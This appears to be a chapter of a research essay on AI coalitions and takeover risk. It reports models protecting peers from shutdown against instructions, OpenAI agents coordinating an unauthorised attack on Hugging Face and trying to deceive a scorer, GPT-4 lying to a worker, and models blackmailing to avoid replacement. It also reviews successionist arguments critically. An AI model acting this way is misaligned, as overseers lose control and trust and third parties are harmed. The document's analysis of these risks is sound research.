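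No people took part in the experiment. The instructions also described each agent as a middle-school student, so it isn't clear that the agents classed their group as AI. Wang and colleagues accept that they can't say how far the bias would carry over from a laboratory game to real work.

Still, the result is some evidence against the view that copies of one model automatically act as one side. All 64 agents were copies of the same model, and a meaningless label was enough to make them take points from each other. Among those outside their group, they treated people better than copies of themselves.

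Other models behave similarly. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 77 models to complete sentences with openings such as "We are". The completions favoured "us" and disparaged "them" for nearly all the base models, which are trained only to predict text, and for some models with further training. An AI system could therefore learn to favour whatever group its instructions put it in. It would then be a good member of a coalition of humans and AI systems, much like Fraune's students, who spared their robot teammates at the expense of human opponents.

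### A shared taste for AI-written text

Researchers who study discrimination often send employers identical job applications under different names. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to test whether AI models favour things described by an AI. Jan Kulveit, who doubted that AI workers would unite, was a co-author.

The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five AI models write their own versions. Each model then saw a human description and an AI one, without being told which was which, and recommended a product, paper or film. Because the AI descriptions might be better, the researchers also asked people to choose. The table shows how often models and people chose the AI version when GPT-4 had written it.

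| | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The gap between models and people was large for products and much smaller for films. It disappeared when the older GPT-3.5 had written the film summaries, which models chose 56 percent of the time and people 57 percent. The figures for people are rough because there were only 13 human judges, about six for each kind of text. The models are also several generations old.

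If models chose AI text out of loyalty, one might expect each to like its own writing best. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by reanalysing 21,828 of the choices. Once the analysis allowed for differences in how attractive each model's text was and how readily each model chose AI text, models favoured their own text by an average of 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The model that wrote a set of texts liked them more than any other model did in only 4 of 15 cases.

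The data would almost certainly have shown a five-point preference, but they can't rule out one of two or three points. They provide even less evidence on whether models favour others from the same company, because only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared a developer. Those two favoured each other's writing slightly less than expected.

Żatuchin also reanalysed a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which models did seem to favour their own text, by about 15 points. The models answered questions using two passages, one of which an AI had written. A model's own passage would usually agree with the answer the model would have given without any passages, so the model may have favoured the passage because of that agreement rather than because the model wrote it.

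All of these models, from four competing companies, chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77 percent of the time. This somewhat supports Abram Demski's worry that systems from different companies would have similar faults, and it means a company can't assume that a competitor's model will be an independent check on its own model.

But models can share a taste without being loyal to one another, and the order of the texts easily overrode this taste. In the 27 sets of choices that Żatuchin could check, the model typically chose by position in about 40 percent of cases, picking whichever text came first, or whichever came second, regardless of who had written it.

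People could lose out from this preference even if no AI system aimed for that result. Laurito and colleagues warn that if companies let AI models choose products or job applicants, people who can't or won't pay for AI writing help may lose business and jobs. If AI agents later traded on their own account, they might deal mostly with each other. That would be closer to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and his co-authors describe than to a takeover, since it would require no coordination.

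### Protecting colleagues

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that models from six companies sometimes protected other AI models from shutdown, against their instructions. This looks much more like taking sides than preferring a certain writing style does.

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the researchers didn't know why the models protected each other. The models might have been playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data or overgeneralizing a rule against causing harm, or they might really have wanted to preserve the others. The researchers also mentioned the possibility of "AI solidarity". Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute, quoted on the website The Slop, urged caution about that idea.

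The researchers hadn't yet tested whether models would do the same for a person. A later replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the general pattern in most of its tests, then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired after a bad review. The four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI, and the differences were not statistically significant. The paper concludes that the behaviour doesn't seem to come from loyalty to AI in particular.

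The replication was fairly small, so it could have missed a modest preference for AI colleagues, and it didn't establish what causes the behaviour. But if solidarity with other AI systems were the main cause, we would expect a clear difference, especially since losing a job seems less serious than being deleted.

The behaviour is still a problem for people who want to use AI to supervise AI, as Kulveit expects owners to do. A supervisor that covers for its colleagues is unreliable whether it acts out of solidarity or misplaced kindness. However, the same tendency might lead an AI system to protect the people it works with, even from another AI.

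### Agents that organised themselves

The agents that organised themselves in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days working at the company and describe the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the other works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

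OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Each was supposed to work alone, and many had impossible tasks. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in a software store the others were also using, and it asked for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages.

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for clues about how the test was scored. OpenAI's agents had already been using similar message boards during training since May. The company had found one and tried to stop the messages in early July, as Fortune (2026) reported, but the agents found another way to communicate.

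Within a day, the agents had developed a rough form of management. The founder was running out of computing budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer reasoned that it should delegate, and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from the newcomer, directly or indirectly.

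The agents also developed rules for claiming a job, telling others to wait and vetoing risky plans. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes one agent that wanted to contact a real person but gave up when another agent vetoed the idea. Unlike Pettit's strangers on the beach, these agents had a way of making further plans, so they came closer to being a group agent.

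Some agents gave up their own chance of passing. The group needed volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's task, and recruiting agents pressured others to take part. They looked for agents that had little budget left or believed they had already disqualified themselves. One such agent reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that expects to fail anyway loses little by helping, so this is less impressive than a soldier's sacrifice. But it does mean a group of agents can get around the free-rider problem by finding the members with the least to lose.

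### Where the agents' cooperation failed

The agents duplicated each other's work and sometimes came into conflict over shared machines. Agents sometimes forged messages from one another, and the group eventually developed a way to sign messages to prove who had sent them. So even agents running on the same model couldn't assume they could trust each other, and they needed some of the same safeguards that people use.

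The agents made their biggest mistake together. They had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues believe that OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had. A more varied group might have included an agent that doubted this belief, or at least tested it.

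The group also depended on a few coordinators. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including the leaders of the attack, probably because something outside the group had shut them down. Activity fell sharply, and the next day Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. The alliance against Qin in 247 BCE was similarly dependent on its commander, but Qin had to use bribes and rumours to remove him, whereas the owner of the computers can switch an AI coordinator off.

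The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long records, which is an important reason to be careful with this account. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident. They made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies, but they aren't confident that they would have. If AI systems ever did act as one side, people would have serious difficulty investigating them this way.

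### Scores for coordination capacity

The incident gives some evidence on all five parts of coordination capacity, at least for agents from one company. The last column is mostly inference because these studies include no observations of agents from competing companies trying to organise together.

| | Agents from one company | Agents from competing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating | Strong. They found a channel despite measures to isolate them, but it left a record that OpenAI could read. | Uncertain. They share fewer internal systems, but could use public websites. |
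| Agreeing on an aim | Strong when they have similar tasks. Over 90 percent of the agents active on the board during the attack joined it. | Weaker, because their owners give them different and often conflicting tasks. |
| Making promises binding | Weak. Recruiters asked agents to honour commitments but had no obvious way to make them. | Weak, unless they can inspect each other's code or aims. |
| Punishing defectors | Weak. An agent close to the end of its budget has little to fear. | Weak, although one could report another to its owner. |
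| Acting in time | Very strong. Hundreds of agents changed plans within hours. | Probably strong once they had a channel and an agreement. |

People have courts, contracts and police to enforce promises, but they can take weeks or years to agree. In a short conflict, the AI agents' speed could matter more than their lack of enforceable promises. A longer conflict would give people time to use their institutions and the agents more chances to betray each other.

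These scores could change quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. Companies that want their agents to work well in teams have reason to improve the weak parts, and much of what helps agents work together would also help them conspire. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may be why they accepted assignments from strangers so readily.

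### Cooperating against a rule, or against people

The OpenAI agents could coordinate, but that doesn't show they shared an aim against people. In every case the investigators saw, agents that wanted to falsify their records were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human readers. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it would help them pass a test. One agent chose not to delete or restart the company's systems because it saw "huge ethical risks", but it kept using its illegal access.

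This is only partly reassuring, since AI systems could take over without hating anybody. Here several hundred agents knowingly broke into another company's computers over something as minor as a test score. One reasoned that the attack was outside the scope of its task, but added, "peers doing it. We should continue." An agent that wouldn't have started the attack might still join in once others had, much as one defection led to the next in the example with three factions.

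According to Axios, only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI what was going on, and none did. Tom Davidson had hoped that some AI systems would inform on others that were planning a takeover. His idea involved people offering informers a good deal, so this wasn't a fair test of it. But it does suggest that people shouldn't expect a warning from AI systems just because many of them know about a plot.

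However, these agents had only narrow reasons to work together. They were all taking the same kind of test, and many had the same hopeless problem. About 95 percent ran on a single unreleased model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so two models did work together, but both came from OpenAI and were seeking the same kind of score. For a takeover, agents would need an aim that outlasted the test and gave them a reason to work with other people's agents.

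Agents from competing companies would often have reasons to work against each other. One might be negotiating a price with the other, or guarding a network the other was trying to enter. Both might prefer AI-written prose, and either might be reluctant to see the other shut down, but these tendencies wouldn't necessarily make them abandon their tasks to form an alliance. Similarly, opposing lawyers who went to the same school and like each other can still try to win for their clients.

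## Statements and surveys: who would welcome rule by AI?

Some people might side with AI systems because they think AI ought to be in charge, unlike Tlaxcala's rulers, who joined Cortés out of fear of the Aztecs. Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. The researcher Andrew Critch named the view, according to *Alignment and succession*, a critical essay from the blog No Set Gauge.

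Successionists may claim that succession is inevitable, permissible or good, and these claims are easy to confuse. Someone who thinks AI will inevitably replace us might still try to delay it, as doctors do with death. Someone who thinks it is permissible for people to hand over power if they all agree might still hope that they won't. A person who thinks succession is good has a reason to help bring it about.

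The kind of replacement also matters. *Alignment and succession* distinguishes replacing people as decision-makers from replacing them as the ones who have experiences. People might live on in comfort after the first kind, but there might be no people left after the second.

### Moravec's mind children

In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) made an early case that succession is inevitable. He argued that advancing technology and economic competition would produce machines far more intelligent than people within decades. A company that uses better and cheaper machines can undercut one that doesn't, so even owners who dislike the change have to follow.

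In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. He welcomed this because he saw the machines as "children of our minds" who would learn our skills and share our goals, and he thought parents want their children to outdo them. When Dike Blair asked him about humanity's future in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec said he saw no alternative to retirement and that the trick was to "handle this retirement gracefully". Robin Hanson also used the comparison to retirement in his argument about living under shared laws.

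Few people would have reason to fear machines that shared our goals. But takeover arguments start from the worry that developers don't know how to build such machines, and calling the machines children doesn't solve that problem.

### Sutton's argument from human disunity

The best-known successionist among AI researchers is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

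1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people don't agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The first step of Sutton's argument makes human division a premise, since a united humanity could decide to stop at step two or three. But people can agree to stop an activity without agreeing on how to run the world. Governments had no common view on that in 1987, yet they agreed to phase out CFCs. Stopping an activity requires agreement only among those who can carry it out or cut off the supplies it needs. If superintelligence eventually becomes cheap to build, however, that group might include almost everyone, and Sutton would be closer to being right.

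The last step is plausible if the gap in intelligence is very large. When the gap is small, intelligence is a poor guide to who has power, and people sometimes work for bosses less intelligent than they are. Sutton's conclusion is also broader than it first seems, because it covers people who have augmented themselves with AI as well as AI systems. And "eventually" could mean in ten years or a thousand, which matters a great deal to anyone alive today.

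Sutton has separate reasons for thinking succession would be good. In his view, people have wanted to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building a mind would be a triumph of that effort. He also sees it as one of the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and improve themselves. He thinks we can choose whether to regard them as our offspring or as strangers. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, he urged people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

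Patel objected that kinship isn't enough, since Nazis were human too and we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people already have little control over governments or nuclear weapons, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. Patel replied that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted.

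Some of Sutton's remarks go further. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said our understanding and consciousness could continue "without meat humans". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* essay, quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

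But Sutton told Patel that any change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument, because humanity can't volunteer if it has no way to reach a decision. Individuals could agree to succession for themselves, but their neighbours would have to live under the same AI.

### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to develop technology as fast as possible, founded by the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from a theory in physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use up more energy. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as successive examples of this tendency. They conclude that the universe favours larger and more intelligent civilisations, and that people should help this process along. E/acc has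 "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so those civilisations need not be human.

The best part of this argument is that no central authority knows enough to steer a whole civilisation, and that suppressing experiments may destroy the variety a civilisation needs to adapt. Many people who want humanity to survive could agree with this. But it is an argument for letting people try different things, and a single AI that took over could suppress variety more thoroughly than any government.

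The argument from physics is much weaker. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her body to nourish younger living things. Even if physics favoured her death, her family would have no reason to want it. *Alignment and succession* adds that anybody who valued entropy, the physicists' measure of disorder, for its own sake should prefer a dispersed cloud of gas to a civilisation, because the gas has the most entropy.

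The movement has had influential supporters. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's company. That doesn't mean they accept human extinction, since someone can support e/acc mainly because they dislike regulation.

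### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, makes the moral case more directly. He asks his podcast guests how people should create a "worthy successor" and, as the introduction to his *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games* puts it, "what's after man".

In September 2025 Faggella held a symposium on the idea in New York. Vox reports that he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. On this view, if consciousness gives the universe value, and AI could spread it much further and have forms of experience we can't imagine, it would seem selfish to insist that humans keep carrying it. Most people already think a human life matters more than a mouse's, partly because a person can experience and understand more. Faggella thinks an AI could be as far above us as we are above rodents.

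This argument doesn't support handing power to any AI whatsoever. A system that felt nothing, or that turned the galaxy into copies of one dull machine, would let the flame go out. The astronomer Martin Rees accepts a similar condition in Faggella's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, as the title suggests. So a successionist who follows Faggella might fight a particular takeover because the AI didn't deserve to win. To do that, people would have to be able to tell which AI was worthy, and an unworthy one would have good reason to pretend that it was.

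### What about the people who are alive?

The simplest reply is that people already exist and want to go on living. Mother Jones objected to the e/acc idea that a better world requires new forms of consciousness, arguing that people already have the tools to reduce child deaths and homelessness. A successionist could answer that such gains are tiny compared with what AI minds might experience over billions of years. But most of us don't think creating happiness justifies killing someone who objects, and a doctor shouldn't kill an unhappy patient even if two happier people could replace them.

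AI systems may experience nothing at all. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) points out that training can make a system behave as if it had human values without giving it anything like human motives. If advanced AI had no feelings, even people who welcome the transformation of humanity should see its rise as a disaster. Beff Jezos and bayeslord answer that unconscious intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, but they give no evidence that consciousness helps an intelligence compete.

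Wrongly handing power to AI systems would be worse than wrongly withholding it. If the systems turn out to be conscious and worthy, people who waited a century to hand over power would have lost a century, but if the systems turn out to feel nothing, people who had handed over power might never get it back. A reader of *Alignment and succession* pointed out that keeping people in charge could cause enormous suffering to conscious AI systems in the meantime. That is a strong reason to study how AI systems should be treated, but people can treat them better without giving them control of everything.

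Even conscious AI systems might not continue what we value. *Alignment and succession* imagines somebody who wants to replace real forests with plastic ones that are greener and have more birds. Someone who loves forests may not be able to list everything good about them, so a copy could match the whole list and still be worse. One reader replied that the plastic forests made the argument too easy, and described a better forest with redwood-sized trees, peaches, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. The reader has a point, since the present version of something may not be the best. But people could visit such a forest and reject it, whereas they couldn't reject their AI successors after going extinct.

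Of the replies to successionists, the lack of consent is the most relevant to takeover. Jan Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that people with views like Sutton's were "playing dice with humanity's future". A successionist who insists on voluntary change can accept Kulveit's argument but would then have to oppose any takeover, because a takeover is by definition against most people's will.

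### The charge of species bias

In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for refusing to let digital minds take over. The charge is that favouring humans is like racism. If skin colour doesn't affect how much someone's suffering matters, perhaps being made of silicon rather than flesh doesn't either.

A stronger version of this view came from a reader of *Alignment and succession*, who asked why we should count people in ten thousand years as "us" and AIs as "them" when those people's values may be as foreign to us as an AI's. The reader felt no more attached to a distant human civilisation than to a distant AI one.

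Nina Panickssery argues in *Why I am not a successionist* that it is legitimate to prefer our own descendants even if an AI would score higher on some objective measure. She imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and kind, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She thinks the chimpanzees could reasonably prefer a future in which their own descendants slowly evolved into something like people.

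Whether this preference is a prejudice depends partly on what it leads to. Parents may spend more on their own children than on a neighbour's, but they may not harm the neighbour's child to benefit their own. Similarly, we could care more about human descendants than about AI systems and still owe those systems decent treatment.

The charge of bias also does not apply to many objections to takeover. If a race of wiser and happier humans arrived from another planet and proposed to sterilise everyone here, we would object even though they belonged to our species. People can give up any special loyalty to their species and still oppose a takeover because it would deprive billions of people of control over their own lives.

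### Why the idea spreads

In his 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit considers why people might adopt successionism whether or not it is true. Many people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it might kill everyone. They also want to think of themselves as good, and may be sad that machines will surpass them at the work they love. Kulveit thinks these conflicting thoughts are painful, so people look for a story that resolves them, and successionism offers one in which the builder is a hero and the end of humanity is progress.

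The story can draw on ideas that many people already accept, such as guilt about the environment and the belief that history is moving in a set direction. It can also build on campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals, which taught people to care about those they had once excluded. Kulveit adds that AI systems may themselves spread softer versions of it, since systems that claim to be conscious or talk about partnership with people can attract support.

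This plausibly explains why the idea appeals to AI developers in particular, but Kulveit doesn't measure how many of them hold it or what changed their minds. Opponents could also hold their view because it is comforting, for example if they want to believe humans are special. Kulveit knows that explaining a belief doesn't refute it, and he gives his objections separately. One is that successionists often argue that some kind of succession might be good someday, then treat this as support for the kind that the current race between AI companies would produce.

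### De Garis's war between humans

If successionism spread widely enough, people might fight each other over it before any AI system joined in. In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis predicted in 2008 that the question of whether to build "artilects", or godlike artificial intellects, would dominate world politics later this century. In his forecast, Cosmists, who want to build artilects, eventually fight a war with Terrans, who want to stop them, and billions of people die. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding machine parts to their brains.

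De Garis explains the war in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*. The Terrans fear that artilects might one day exterminate people as pests. To save the species, they are willing to kill the Cosmists if the Cosmists insist on building artilects. The Cosmists expect this and prepare to defend themselves. Like the players in Salib and Goldstein's game, each camp has a reason to attack because it expects the other to attack.

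His forecast assumes that the camps cannot compromise, but they could agree to build more slowly or to limit what the machines can do. It also assumes that people build artilects because they want godlike machines. Governments and companies have more ordinary reasons. When President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026, he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", meaning that he wanted to beat China. A country can therefore do what the Cosmists want without believing in their cause.

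The Cyborgs may better represent current opinion in Silicon Valley. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many technologists who reject the label "successionist" still want posthumans to replace our species, as long as they become those posthumans themselves. These technologists might oppose an AI takeover but support a future that most people would refuse to join.

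Short public statements can be hard to classify. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", comparing humanity to the small program that starts a computer. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, thought Musk wanted machines to replace people. But a person can regard superintelligence as a success without wanting everyone else to die.

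### Handing over control

More people in the AI industry seem to favour "handoverism", the writer Ruxandra Teslo's term for the view that humanity should survive but entrust its future to a benevolent AI (*Handing over humanity*, 2026). One employee of a large AI company told Teslo that this wasn't his preferred outcome, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence and handing over was much better than everyone dying. The blogger Scott Alexander was more positive. He wrote that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it shared their values, he would rather let it choose the direction for itself and humanity.

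In 2026 the research organisation Forethought published an argument for handing control to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The argument is that such systems may be more virtuous than people, make better decisions and keep up when events move very fast. Those are good reasons to ask AI systems for advice, and perhaps to let them make some decisions. But we would have to know that they were virtuous before giving them power that we couldn't take back.

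A handover to AI that most people accepted would not be a takeover as defined here, but a handover that a few companies arranged without asking anyone could be, even if the AI later treated people well. Teslo complains that supporters of a handover rarely explain how most people would come to consent.

We don't know how many insiders hold these views. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI, with higher support inside AI companies. The estimate is a guess, not a survey result, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks. Williams also reports that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejected the idea in late November 2026, but doubts that he meant it.

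Attendance at Faggella's symposium is weak evidence too. Vox found people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI there, and a researcher from a major AI company said cheerfully that he didn't mind if no humans survived. But former congressman Brad Carson also attended and told the audience that AI should remain a tool.

### What the public wants

Ordinary Americans are much more cautious. For its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the Sentience Institute polled nationally representative samples of US adults once in 2021 and twice in 2023. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report results from 3,500 responses in total. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five later national polls, and *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a poll by Blue Rose Research.

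| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2021 and 2023, in Anthis and colleagues | Should sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings, have legal rights? | 38% in favour |
| AIMS, in Anthis and colleagues | Should the law ban sentient AI? | 69% in favour |
| AIMS, in Anthis and colleagues | Should the law ban AI that is smarter than people? | 63% in favour |
| Five national polls, 2026, in Hendrix | Is AI moving too fast, or should it slow down? | 55% to 77% said yes, depending on the poll and its wording |
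| Blue Rose Research, just over 2,000 Americans, reported in November 2026 by Teslo | What do people think of Silicon Valley's visions of a future with AI? | Americans did not find them desirable |

These results don't fit well with de Garis's picture of two large camps. If most people would ban AI that is smarter than they are, Terrans greatly outnumber Cosmists, at least in the United States. But people who answer a survey don't have to act on their answers. Those who favour a ban in principle may still use AI every day, and might change their minds if an AI system could cure their child.

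None of these questions measures whether people would accept replacement by AI, or whether they would trust an AI system more than their politicians. *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the AIMS results, reports that only 23 percent of US adults trusted AI companies in 2023. That figure doesn't show whether they would prefer rule by politicians to rule by AI, because someone who distrusts AI companies might distrust Congress more.

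The way researchers recruit participants also affects the answers. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report putting the AIMS questions in 2024 to a national sample and to people on Prolific, a website where volunteers take part in studies for pay. The two groups' answers differed substantially, even though the Prolific group closely matched the population in age and sex. This is a reason to be careful with experiments that use online volunteers to study attitudes to AI.

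### Caring about AI systems without wanting them to rule

If the AIMS figures of 38 and 69 percent describe the same respondents, at least 7 percent supported both legal rights for sentient AI and a ban on creating it. These views are compatible, because a person might want to avoid creating beings that could suffer and also want to protect any that somebody creates anyway. Legal protection need not include political power, just as laws against cruelty to animals protect dogs without giving them a vote.

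A right not to suffer gives an AI system no power over people, while a right to own property or vote might. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have some economic rights because they think this would make people safer, so people can support even those rights without sympathizing with AI. Sutton goes further. He has suggested regarding some AI systems as citizens and called it unethical to treat powerful ones as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

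Pope Leo XIV objects to AI rights for another reason. He told AI scientists on 30 October that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). If a court could blame an AI system for a fatal error, the company that built it might escape blame. This is a serious objection to making AI systems legally responsible for their actions, but a weaker one to protecting them from cruelty, since that protection needn't excuse anyone.

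An AI system could still use people's sympathy to help it take over. Someone who would never vote for rule by AI might help a system avoid deletion if it seemed to be begging for its life. That person would be trying to prevent a death, much as the AI models in the peer-preservation experiments may have been.

### A few people in the right jobs

If 5 percent of voters wanted AI to rule, they would lose every election, but the same share could matter much more among people who control the computers. Suppose twenty employees could each release an AI system from their company's control, and each has a 5 percent chance of being willing to do so. The chance that at least one is willing is 64 percent, or 18 percent if each has only a 1 percent chance.

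A company can greatly reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve any dangerous step. If there are ten separate pairs and each person has a 5 percent chance of being willing, the chance that both members of at least one pair are willing is about 2.5 percent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that employees' views are independent. Successionists might seek out the same jobs or persuade their colleagues, which would make the rule less effective.

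Believing in succession is also very different from being willing to break the law to bring it about. Sutton wants change to be voluntary, and Faggella's followers would have to decide that this particular AI was worthy. Some believers could influence events without breaking any rules, such as by advising a government or voting on a company's safety committee. In *AI 2027*, the committee voted 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, so one changed vote would have produced a tie.

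People who think succession is inevitable but do not welcome it could be dangerous in a less obvious way. The AI company employee who told Teslo that nobody could stop superintelligence was not hoping for humanity to lose power. But an employee who shared his view might, like the defeatists in Park and Tegmark's model, see little point in delaying a system's release after noticing that it was hiding something.

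## Case reports: people who act on behalf of AI systems

Successionist belief is only one reason someone might help an AI system against other people. Here, a collaborator is anyone who helps AI systems gain power over others, knowingly or not. Spies and conquerors have found helpers with various motives, and the table pairs a historical example of each motive with the closest case involving AI.

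| Motive | Wartime or political example | Closest AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | The CIA officer Aldrich Ames sold secrets to the Soviet Union for about $2.5 million. | People take jobs from AI agents on the website RentAHuman. |
| Deception | A NATO interpreter gave documents to an East German agent who she thought worked for Denmark. | In a 2023 test, GPT-4 persuaded a worker that it was a person with poor eyesight. |
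| Attachment | Gabriele Gast, a West German intelligence analyst, spied for East Germany after falling in love with one of its agents. | Users campaigned to keep the model GPT-4o. |
| Belief | The physicist Klaus Fuchs, a communist, gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. | Users spread their chatbots' messages and campaign for AI rights. |
| Fear | The Czechoslovak president Emil Hácha accepted German occupation in 1939 after a threat to bomb Prague. | None known. |
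| Ambition | Franz von Papen helped make Hitler chancellor in 1933, expecting to control him. | None known, though researchers have described how it could happen. |

No AI system was taking over in any of these cases, so the people in the last column aren't collaborators. But they did do things for AI systems, some without knowing it.

### Hired, deceived or threatened

On RentAHuman, which opened on 1 February 2026, people list their skills and hourly rates, and AI agents pay them in cryptocurrency for jobs such as making deliveries, taking photographs or attending events (Built In, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). The founders, Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani, had 130 applicants by the morning after it opened.

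It is unclear how many people use the site. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* repeated Liteplo's figure of 10,000 users within 48 hours, but described the site as probably a joke. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* contrasted the site's claim of more than 70,000 registered people with the 83 visible profiles researchers could find. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported that by July the site was claiming more than 776,000 sign-ups.

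Signing up often didn't lead to work. Landes mentions only about 70 AI agents, and a $40 post-office pickup that attracted 30 applicants but had still not been done. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing in two days of work on the site. So an AI system that needed errands done would probably find plenty of volunteers but might have trouble getting them to finish the job.

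JURIST points out that the agent usually works for a company or a developer, so these workers are serving other people through an AI. They aren't showing loyalty to AI. But if an agent had escaped from its owner, a worker might see the same job advertisement.

The best-known case of deception comes from a safety test that OpenAI described in March 2023. GPT-4 needed a person to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The worker it contacted asked whether it was a robot, and it answered that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle. The AI did not act alone, since researchers had set up the test and were carrying out its actions on the website. But the case shows that a person who asks whether they are dealing with an AI can still be deceived into helping it.

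There is no well-documented case of someone helping an AI system out of fear of it. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, AI models tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Threats also have a disadvantage that pay and deception don't, because they show the victim who the enemy is. An AI may benefit more from people's fear of other people, as Cortés did when Tlaxcala's rulers sided with him against the Aztecs.

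### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could be several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. Developers can still pay to use GPT-4o until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

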